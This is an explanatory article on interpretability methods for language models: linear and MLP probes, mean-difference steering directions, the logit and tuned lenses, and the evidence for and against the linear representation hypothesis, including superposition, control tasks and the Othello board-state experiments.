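# When linear probes and mean-difference directions work in language models, and when they fail

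## Probes, mean-difference directions and the logit lens explained

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms them through many layers, and outputs a probability for every word or word-piece that might come next. The intermediate lists contain much information about the text, and researchers in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) have two simple tools to extract it. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether a film review is favourable, from a weighted sum of the numbers. A mean-difference direction is the average list for favourable reviews minus the average list for unfavourable ones. Adding it to the model's numbers while the model runs can push the output towards praise. Both tools rely on the assumption that the model represents the property along a straight line. This assumption, called the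 linear representation hypothesis, holds in some cases and fails in others.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all modern language models are transformers, neural networks that first split their input into tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". An embedding step then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training.

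These vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3), and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token to another. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sport, in Keller and Eisenmann's example, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a small neural network that works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each takes its input from it and adds a result back, so that the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. As a formula:

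h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector for one token as it enters layer ℓ, called the token's activation at that layer. F_ℓ is the function that layer computes. The activation has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

After the last layer, the model normalises the activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

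There is no particular reason to expect a concept to sit in a single entry of the residual stream, such as entry 512, rather than along a direction that combines several entries. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, without changing what the model does. Each layer also begins by applying a linear map to the stream, so a weighted sum of entries is about the easiest thing for it to compute. This makes linear layouts plausible but doesn't prove that models use them, because the MLPs are nonlinear and could also work with a concept that lies along a curve.

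### Reading a concept and pushing on it

Take 2,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) did in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Run each one through the model and keep the activation h at its last token, where attention has had the chance to gather up the whole review. A linear probe computes

score(h) = w·h + b

which means: multiply each entry of h by its weight in w, add up the products, and add a constant b. Training picks w and b so that positive reviews score above zero and negative ones below. A common measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive review scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing.

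An MLP probe does the same job with a hidden layer in between:

score(h) = u·φ(Wh + c) + b

The function φ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. It lets an MLP probe detect patterns that no weighted sum can. Suppose one entry of the activation holds a reviewer's verdict on the acting (+1 or −1), another holds the verdict on the plot, and the probe has to tell whether the two verdicts differ. A linear probe cannot do this, but an MLP probe can with two hidden units. One unit computes acting minus plot, and the other computes plot minus acting. After φ sets any negative result to zero, the sum of the two is positive only when the verdicts differ.

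A flexible probe may learn the task from its training labels and reveal little about the model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this objection to Hewitt and Liang (2019). Researchers usually guard against the problem with a control task, in which they train the same probe on shuffled labels. Any success on the control task comes from the probe's own capacity.

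The mean-difference direction needs no training at all. With μ₁ for the average activation over the positive reviews and μ₀ for the average over the negative ones, it is

v = μ₁ − μ₀

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) describes the straight line through the two averages and projects activations onto it, to see how cleanly the two groups come apart. Used this way, with a threshold somewhere between the averages, v is itself a linear probe. Its more common use is steering:

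h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. If the method works, a positive α makes the model continue "The film was" more favorably, and a negative α less favorably. A large α will also change the model's predictions on text unrelated to films. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measure how much each direction shifts the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences, and compare directions only at an equal shift.

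The probe weights w are fitted to tell the two groups apart, while the mean difference v measures how much their averages differ in each entry. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, and people do steer with probe weights, but w and v can point in different directions. A good classifier gives less weight to entries that vary a lot within each group, because they make its score noisy. If the group averages differ by the same amount in two uncorrelated entries, but the second has nine times the variance within each group, the mean difference gives both entries equal weight, while the best linear classifier gives the first nine times the weight of the second.

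Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish displacements from probe weights by how they transform when the coordinates change. If every activation h is rewritten as Ah, for some invertible matrix A, a displacement v becomes Av, but probe weights w must become A^(−⊤)w, the inverse transpose of A applied to w, to give the same scores. Similarly, switching from metres to centimetres turns a length of 2 into 200 but divides a price per unit length by 100. Turning a probe into a displacement requires a way of measuring lengths and angles in activation space, which the probe alone does not determine.

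The difference matters in practice, at least for truthfulness and sentiment, the concepts that Sadeghi and Becker tested most fully. In all three of their models, which had 8 to 12 billion parameters, the direction that best detected each concept was not the one that best steered it.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Probes need labelled examples. The logit lens instead uses the model's own vocabulary to interpret an activation. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the final logits equal

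Norm[h_ℓ + (everything the later layers add)] · W_U

where Norm is the final normalisation and W_U the unembedding. The logit lens leaves out the later additions:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = Norm[h_ℓ] · W_U

If we apply the logit lens halfway through a model to the last token of "The film was a complete", it might already rank "disaster" near the top, which would suggest that the model had largely computed its prediction by then.

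The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found it unreliable on some other models. On one test passage, it gave nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. The lens also systematically favoured some tokens. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token probabilities over text differed from the model's final averages by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

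Belrose and colleagues give two reasons. The later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, so that leaving it out shifts every reading. And the way the model encodes information drifts from layer to layer, whereas the unembedding fits only the last one. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned offset b_ℓ for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

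Training adjusts the correction until the lens output matches the model's own final probabilities as closely as possible. It uses no human labels, which reduces the risk that the lens learns things the model has not. As a further check, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model's activations. Those directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too.

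Researchers can also apply the logit lens to a direction v instead of an activation. Multiplying v by the unembedding gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones v would promote if it reached the output unchanged. A sentiment direction is output-aligned if its top tokens are words like "wonderful" and "superb" rather than unrelated fragments. A direction that isn't output-aligned may still steer the model.

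### The linear representation hypothesis

Lee and colleagues counted 16 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2023, and 612 by December 2025. Its meaning isn't fully settled. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) separated two versions that people often conflated. The weak version is that networks represent some or many of their features, meaning any properties or variables they use, as directions in activation space. The strong version is that they represent all or the vast majority of their features this way.

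Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the weak form was well supported but warned that no number of examples of it would establish the strong form. Researchers had searched for directions and found them, which is little evidence about what else the network might be doing. Taken literally, the strong form covers all features, so one clear exception would refute it. A possible exception is that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. However, Yao and colleagues note that a circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, so someone who allows a feature to have several dimensions can still call it linear. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that its title should have said outright that the strong hypothesis is wrong.

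There is also the question of what "linear" means. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three senses in use:

- **Subspace.** The differences between paired items all point the same way: "queen" minus "king" runs parallel to "woman" minus "man".
- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read off the concept, for example the probability that the output will be in French.
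- **Intervention.** Adding a vector changes the concept and leaves others alone, as when the output switches from English to French but keeps its meaning.

Park and colleagues proved that the senses connect under certain conditions, and the first step is short. Write λ for the activation that the model multiplies by the unembedding, and γ(y) for the unembedding's vector for token y. The softmax makes the probability of y proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so

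log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king"))

The model's choice between the two words is therefore a linear function of its last activation. If the differences for other male–female pairs are parallel to this one, a single direction measures the concept for all of them. Such a direction also avoids a weakness of trained probes, which can confuse concepts that are correlated in the training sample. For example, if the French text in the sample were mostly about men, a probe for French could also measure maleness.

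The argument depends on the softmax, so it covers only the final layer. Lee and colleagues object that much of the literature uses it to justify linear methods at intermediate layers, where it does not apply. They add that the three senses leave out the ordinary trained probe, which learns its weights from labelled examples and may not find the direction in the formula. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also splits the hypothesis into linear representation, which concerns how a model stores its features, and linear accessibility, which concerns whether a linear readout can recover them. The paper proves that there is a gap between what linear and nonlinear readouts can achieve even when the features are stored linearly.

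Lee and colleagues propose that researchers stop asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. They argue that the weak form cannot fail, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some" features. A claim becomes testable only once it names a model, a layer, a precisely defined feature and a dataset, because the answer can change with any of the four. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. A model trained on the board game Othello appeared to represent pieces nonlinearly when probed for "black" and "white", but almost perfectly linearly when probed for "mine" and "yours".

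With the four fixed, Lee and colleagues call a feature linearly represented if some W and b satisfy

average over the dataset of loss(Wh + b, correct label) ≤ ε

The loss could be the error rate, and ε is the largest acceptable error. This makes the claim falsifiable, but the verdict depends on ε, and a researcher who picks ε after seeing the results can pass or fail almost any probe. The second condition is that the model uses the information, so a specified change to the activation must produce the corresponding change in the model's output. A probe cannot show this, because activations may contain information that never affects the output.

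### Readable, steerable, output-aligned

Lee and colleagues define use only for features that have already passed the reading test, and neither of their conditions mentions the vocabulary. Evidence on probes and mean-difference directions has to answer three questions, and it is safer to keep them apart. For a given model, layer, feature and dataset:

1. Is the concept readable? Can a linear probe predict it on examples it was not trained on, and does an MLP probe do much better?
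2. Is it steerable? Does adding αv change the output in the intended way, without comparable damage elsewhere?
3. Is it output-aligned? Does the unembedding, with or without the tuned lens's correction, map the direction to tokens that name or express the concept?

A transformer's architecture does not guarantee that the answers will agree. A probe can find information that no later layer uses, in which case adding the probe's direction to the activations does nothing. A direction can steer the model even though its top tokens look random, if later layers convert it into something else before the unembedding. A direction can also have the right top tokens but little effect when added, because later layers may remove it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons clear parts of the residual stream by writing the negative of what they find there.

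## What the mathematics says about linear readouts and mean differences

How much a good probe's direction differs from the mean difference depends on how the activations vary within each class, as an example with two entries shows.

### The best linear classifier

Suppose the activations for positive reviews form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud around their average μ₁, the negative ones form a cloud around μ₀, and both clouds have the same shape. The covariance matrix Σ describes this shape. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry within a class, and its other cells measure how strongly two entries rise and fall together. The density of a cloud with average μ at the point h is proportional to

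exp(−½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

If both classes are equally common, the classifier with the fewest errors picks whichever class has the higher density at h. Because Σ is the same for both, the terms that are quadratic in h cancel in the ratio of the densities, which leaves

log [density of positives / density of negatives] = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

This is a weighted sum of the entries of h, so no classifier can outperform a linear probe here. The weights are w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), whereas the mean-difference direction is v = μ₁ − μ₀. w and v point in the same direction when the entries of h are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but rarely otherwise.

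In a simple example, activations have two entries. Within each class, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The class averages differ by 1 in the first entry and are equal in the second, so the mean difference is v = (1, 0), and classifying with v uses only the first entry. If the threshold is halfway between the averages, each average is half a standard deviation from the threshold, and the classifier is right about 69% of the time.

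The best weights are proportional to (1, −0.9). The second entry on its own carries no information about the class, but it shares most of its noise with the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second entry keeps the gap between the averages at 1 and cuts the variance from 1 to 0.19. Each average now lies 1.15 standard deviations from the threshold, and accuracy rises to about 87%. The cosine between the best weights and the mean difference is 1/√1.81, or about 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees.

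Researchers usually train probes by logistic regression, which adjusts the weights step by step to make the correct labels more probable. Given enough data from two such clouds, it arrives at w. But if the classes are balanced and the weights start at zero, the first step goes along v, because it adds every positive example to the weights and subtracts every negative one, all scaled by the same amount. A probe therefore stays close to the mean difference if its training stops early or heavily penalizes large weights.

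This may be part of why measured angles vary so much. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic-regression and mean-difference directions for compassion and honesty. The average cosines for compassion were 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty they were 0.94 and 0.80, with the lowest value where the honest and dishonest examples were hardest to separate. Sadeghi and Becker instead computed their probes from the formula for w, after adding the average variance to each diagonal cell of Σ. These probes had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. They classified held-out texts much better, with an AUROC of about 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference.

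### Which vector to add

In the two-entry example, adding the best probe's weights to an activation raises the first entry and lowers the second by nearly as much. But positive examples do not have lower second entries, and the probe's second weight is negative only to cancel noise. The step also moves the activation to a region where few activations lie, since the two entries normally rise and fall together. A step of length 1 covers one standard deviation along v and about three along w.

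Sadeghi and Becker relate w and v using a formula from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues addressed the same problem in brain imaging. Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance of all the activations gives the probe's pattern, which is how each entry of the activations changes on average as the probe's score rises. For the best probe, this pattern is proportional to v, so v is what the filter w responds to when it detects the concept.

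This doesn't settle which vector to add, because the effect depends on how the later layers use the activation. If they compute a score β·h, then adding a vector u changes the score by β·u, and the most effective u of a given length points along β. Because β isn't known in advance, Nora Belrose made a worst-case argument for the mean difference in a post for the research group EleutherAI.

β·v must be positive if the model's score predicts the researcher's labels even slightly better than a constant guess would. This holds even if the labels are noisy or the model's concept only correlates with the one the researcher had in mind. If β·v were zero or negative, the positive examples would score no higher on average than the negative ones. With the usual (convex) loss functions, replacing every score with its class average would not raise the expected loss, and neither would then replacing both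 class averages with the overall average. The result would be a constant guess that does at least as well as the original score, which contradicts the assumption that the score beats any constant guess.

Adding v therefore moves the score the right way for every β that meets the assumption. A vector that is not parallel to v has a component at right angles to v, and some allowed β points strongly against that component, so adding the vector can move the score the wrong way. For the two-entry example, the table gives the change in the score after a step of length 1 along each direction, for four possible readouts.

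| Readout β | Accuracy of β as a classifier | Step along v | Step along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 69% | +1.00 | +0.74 |
| (1, −0.9) | 87% | +1.00 | +1.35 |
| (1, 1) | 60% | +1.00 | +0.07 |
| (1, 2) | 57% | +1.00 | −0.59 |

All four readouts beat chance, but in the last row, steering with the better classifier has the opposite of the intended effect. The second row shows where the mean difference falls short: if the model's own readout uses the best weights, adding w has a third more effect than adding the mean difference. Belrose's theorem also does not guarantee a minimum effect, and it covers only scores that are linear in the activation.

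Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness fit the argument. When both directions shifted predictions on neutral text equally, the best probe direction changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* suggests instead that logistic regression may be preferable where the classes overlap, because it optimises their separation. In the two-entry example, though, optimising the separation turns w away from v.

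Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, derive a variant of the mean difference. They take pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a truthful and an untruthful one, and assume that each difference in activations is a noisy sample of one true direction. If the samples scatter evenly around that direction, its most likely value is found by scaling each difference to length 1 and adding them up. The scaling keeps pairs with large differences from counting more than others.

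### Exclusive-or and circles

Mean differences can also be used to remove a concept. A second EleutherAI post proves that, for balanced classes with known labels, the smallest edit that hides a concept from linear classifiers adds half the mean difference v to every negative example and subtracts it from every positive one. The class averages then coincide, and no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant guess. The information can survive in nonlinear form. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the label better than networks trained on the original data, because the edit depends on the label.

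Exclusive-or is a natural layout in which the averages coincide from the start. In the film-review example, one entry holds the verdict on the acting and another the verdict on the plot, each +1 or −1, and the concept is whether the verdicts differ:

- They differ at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with average (0, 0).
- They agree at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with average (0, 0).

The mean difference is zero, so it gives no direction to add. A linear probe cannot separate the classes either. Scoring both "differ" points above zero requires w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0, but scoring both "agree" points below zero similarly requires b < 0. Every direction has an AUROC of 0.5. However, a threshold that cuts off one corner classifies three of the four points correctly, so a probe can reach 75% accuracy even when the concept has no direction.

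No other fixed vector would work for steering, because turning agreement into disagreement means flipping one verdict, and the direction of the flip depends on the starting point. For example, flipping the first verdict requires adding (−2, 0) to (1, 1) but (+2, 0) to (−1, −1).

Whether a concept is an exclusive-or depends on what else the model stores. In the Othello model, a piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move or that player is white, but not both. A linear probe can therefore miss colour if the model stores ownership along a direction. This would explain the results that Lee and colleagues quote, 62% to 75% accuracy for colour and 99% for ownership. A later layer could compute the exclusive-or and store the result along its own direction, and a linear probe would find colour from that layer on.

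Concepts arranged in a circle cause a different problem, because no single vector moves each one to the next. Suppose a model placed winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), much as some models do with weekdays. A linear probe can pick out any one season, because a straight line can separate each point from the other three. But the step from winter to spring is (−1, 1), and adding it to summer gives (−2, 1), which is on the spring side of summer instead of the autumn side. Averaging the four steps around the circle doesn't give a usable steering vector either, because they add up to zero. A quarter turn moves every season to the next. It is a linear operation, because a matrix can carry it out, but it can't be done by adding a fixed vector.

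### Random labels in many dimensions

These failures happen in two dimensions. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a linear probe can have the opposite problem and succeed when there is nothing to find.

A linear probe on activations with d entries has m = d + 1 adjustable numbers, counting the constant b. Requiring a score of exactly +1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one gives n linear equations in m unknowns, where n is the number of examples. If n is no larger than m, these equations have a solution whatever the labels are, unless one example's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1.

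For larger n, let C(n, m) be the number of ways to label n points that such a probe can fit. When one more point arrives, each of these labellings extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, and forcing the boundary through a point uses up one adjustable number. Hence

C(n+1, m) = C(n, m) + C(n, m−1)

The probe can therefore fit all 2ⁿ labellings of n examples when n is at most m, and exactly half of them when n = 2m. For activations with 4,096 entries, a common size, m is 4,097, so the probe can fit every labelling of 4,097 examples and half the labellings of 8,194. If someone labelled all 2,000 Yelp reviews by tossing a coin, a linear probe would almost certainly still separate them perfectly, but it would be right only half the time on new reviews.

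The formula for w runs into the same trouble. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker use

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

where I is the identity matrix and λ a positive number. A very large λ gives the mean difference. As λ shrinks towards zero, w approaches the part of v that lies in dimensions where no training example deviates from its class average. All the positive training examples then get one identical score and all the negative ones another. The separation is perfect, and it would be just as perfect with coin-toss labels.

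Testing a probe on held-out examples shows whether it has memorised its labels, but not whether the model learned the concept in training. Even a network with random weights computes many nonlinear combinations of its input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that, with enough of these combinations, a linear probe can read out almost any sufficiently smooth function of the input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes from this that a probe may predict a property the trained model never uses. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a sensible baseline. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* proposes further checks, including whether the probe still works on data unlike its training data.

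### More concepts than dimensions

A model may need to keep track of more concepts than its activations have dimensions. It can do so if only a few are active at a time, by giving them directions that overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, study what this does to linear probes. They write the activation as

h = Dz

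where z lists the strength of every concept and each column of the matrix D, the dictionary, is one concept's direction. This is linear representation in the purest form. The question is whether a linear probe can get z back.

In a two-dimensional example, concept A lies along (1, 0), B along (0.8, 0.6) and C along (0.8, −0.6). If the training texts contain only A and B, the probe h₁ − (4/3)h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the activation's coordinates, recovers the strength of A exactly for any mixture of the two. The probe is perpendicular to B rather than along A, so even without noise a perfect probe need not match the direction of the concept it detects. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* illustrates the same point with a "cat" and a "happy" feature. If a text contains only C, at full strength, the activation is (0.8, −0.6) and the probe returns 1.6 even though A is absent.

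Training on all three concepts does not solve the problem. Suppose only one concept is active at a time, with a strength between 0 and 1, and the task is to tell whether A exceeds one half. The probe must score B and C below its threshold, even at full strength. The midpoint between B and C at full strength is (0.8, 0), which is also the representation of A at strength 0.8. A linear probe's score at this point is the average of its scores for B and C, so it is also below the threshold, and the probe misses A. A nonlinear readout can identify the active concept from the direction of h and then measure its strength.

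If k of N concepts are active at once, nonlinear recovery needs on the order of k·log(N/k) dimensions, and linear recovery needs on the order of (k²/log k)·log(N/k). Barin-Pacela and colleagues take the linear bound from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. For a million concepts with 100 active, they get about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear. A typical model width of 4,096 lies between the two. These figures set unknown constants to one. In the experiments, the constant for nonlinear recovery came out near two, which would raise its requirement to about 1,840 dimensions, still below 4,096. The figures also assume that every concept is read at once, so a probe for a single concept may do well in a space that is too small for reading all of them.

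Barin-Pacela and colleagues drew concept strengths at random, multiplied them by a random dictionary and tested whether different methods could tell if the first concept's strength exceeded 0.5. The first concept appeared only with concepts from one half of the list during training, and only with concepts from the other half in the test. This split penalises a probe that has learned to rely on the concepts that accompanied the first one in training.

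With 100 concepts, 10 active at a time, in 47 dimensions, the linear probe was right on 68% of the new combinations. Sparse coding, which runs a new search for each activation to find a small set of concept directions that add up to it, reached 88% with a dictionary of directions learned from the data. With the true dictionary, it stayed near 97% from 50 to 10,000 concepts, so the activations still contained the information about the concepts. But learning the dictionary became harder as the number of concepts grew, and the linear probe became more accurate than sparse coding with a learned dictionary. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct each activation in a single pass from a few learned directions, were not consistently more accurate than the linear probe.

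Two versions of the work give different reasons why sparse autoencoders failed. The abstract in the conference proceedings attributes the failure to the single-pass encoder and reports that a fresh search improves results even with the autoencoder's own dictionary. The updated text attributes the failure to the dictionary and reports that a fresh search with it does not close the gap. Both versions state that linear probes are insufficient under superposition.

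The evidence from language models is much weaker. Across eight text-classification datasets, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and the linear probe 95.6% on activations from Gemma-2-2B. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, they averaged 92.4% and 92.2%. These tests used familiar combinations of concepts, because no public dataset withholds known combinations in natural text. The failure on new combinations is therefore established only for synthetic data in which h = Dz holds by construction.

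### Why trained models might be linear at all

The best-known theorems cover only the last layer, including Park and colleagues' results and a related analysis by Jiang and colleagues, who argue that next-token training favours linear structure. At that layer, the theory also gives a rule for turning a readout into a steering vector. In Nguyen and Leng's summary, the rule multiplies the difference between the unembedding vectors by the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. Park and colleagues chose this rule so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, count as perpendicular.

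*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives an argument that also applies to earlier layers. Attention heads copy information between tokens by multiplying activations by fixed matrices, and the unembedding is also a fixed matrix. Suppose one of these matrices computes the value of a feature, such as whether a text is about France, as a weighted sum w·h of the activation h in every context. Then the activations from two contexts with the same value can differ only at right angles to w, and everything relevant to the feature lies in a subspace that does not depend on the context.

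The proof is sound, but it assumes linear decodability. It shows that anything a linear component reads must be represented linearly, but it doesn't establish how many concepts a model reads that way.

In the same work, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its unembedding with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in circles, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs. So a linear readout forces a layout that training may or may not produce without it. The experiment changed only the output, but the MLPs inside an ordinary transformer also process activations nonlinearly at every layer.

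Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose a more specific structure. They treat a sentence as a set of fillers (words) in roles (grammatical positions). "The actor will see the chef" becomes

actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector. A linear map then turns the sum into the activation. If this is right, replacing "actor" with "linguist" as the subject shifts the activation by the same vector in every sentence, because all the other terms cancel. Constant offsets and linear probes both follow from the structure.

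Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, using the activation at the full stop. It explained over 60% of the variance in each model, and probes computed from it performed about as well as trained ones. All the sentences followed one template, with 77 occupations and five verbs, so the fit may be worse on ordinary text. The vector for "chef" as a subject also differs from the vector for "chef" as an object, so a mean difference over sentences of both kinds would blend the two.

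## Experiments that compare linear probes with MLP probes

Researchers train linear and MLP probes on the same activations and compare their scores to find out whether language models store concepts in ways that only a nonlinear probe can detect. For example, only an MLP probe can read an exclusive-or.

### The same activations, two probes

The researcher runs labelled texts through a model whose weights stay fixed and saves each text's activation at one layer and one token. The researcher then divides the examples into a training set, a validation set for choosing the probes' settings, and a test set. Both probes use the same three sets. Finally, the researcher calculates the gap, which is the MLP probe's test score minus the linear probe's.

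With unlimited data and perfect training, the best MLP probe could never do worse than the best linear one, because an MLP can copy any linear score. Two hidden units are enough. If φ sets negative numbers to zero, then

w·h = φ(w·h) − φ(−w·h)

When an MLP probe scores clearly lower than a linear probe, training has failed to find a solution that the MLP could represent, usually because there were too few examples or the settings were poorly chosen. This happens in several of the experiments below.

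An MLP probe may outperform a linear probe for several reasons. The model may store the concept along a curve or in separate clusters. The MLP probe may instead have computed the concept from other features that the model stores linearly, or memorised something about the inputs. The researcher may also have trained the linear probe badly.

*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) shows how much a probe can compute on its own, using PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts series such as electricity use. For properties such as volatility, MLP probes reached their top score at the embedding layer, before any further processing by the model. Linear probes started at about 30% to 42% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%, and gained 2.9 to 34.5 percentage points at the model's own MLP. The MLP probes' early success showed only that volatility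 can be calculated from the input. The gain in linear probe accuracy showed where the model put the result into a form that its linear output layer can use.

Researchers can check for this by giving the same MLP probe an input that the model has barely processed. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) ran this check on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In the early layers, an MLP probe for spatial relations scored up to 0.214 on the study's measure, well above the linear probe, but this advantage was gone by layer 10. The MLP probe scored 0.218 on a bare list of the words in each caption, so the early layers had added nothing. A linear probe scored 0.359 on the same lists, so the more flexible probe doesn't always score higher.

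### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

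| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Because the MLP can memorise so much, its small lead on the real tags is not evidence of nonlinear coding. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help, but a much smaller hidden layer did. In a second task, the probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The MLP scored 92.3% and the linear probe 89.0%, but the MLP led by 10.6 points on the control task, so memorisation could explain the whole 3.3-point gap.

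Testing on new sentences does not detect this kind of memorisation, because new sentences contain mostly the same words. A random-label control can measure it only if the labels are attached to something that recurs in the test set, such as a word. If every example gets its own random label, any probe will score about 50% on the test set, whatever its capacity. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report a random-label control with an AUROC of 0.500. That is good evidence that no information leaked from the training set into the test set, but if they shuffled the labels example by example, it doesn't measure what the probe can memorise.

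*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to reasoning models. Its probes predict whether copying an activation out of a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

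*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control task does not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible probe for that task only memorises. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe can memorise, but doesn't show that it did so on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects both the final accuracy and the effort needed to learn the task, and it does not require the researcher to tune the probe's size.

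### Othello

The best-known gap between linear and MLP probes comes from a model trained on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, and the model learned to predict the next square. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet the model's top choice was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

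To test whether the model represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained copy of the model. The error of the MLP probes fell to 1.7%, compared with 25% to 26% on the untrained copy. Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the MLP probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. They concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

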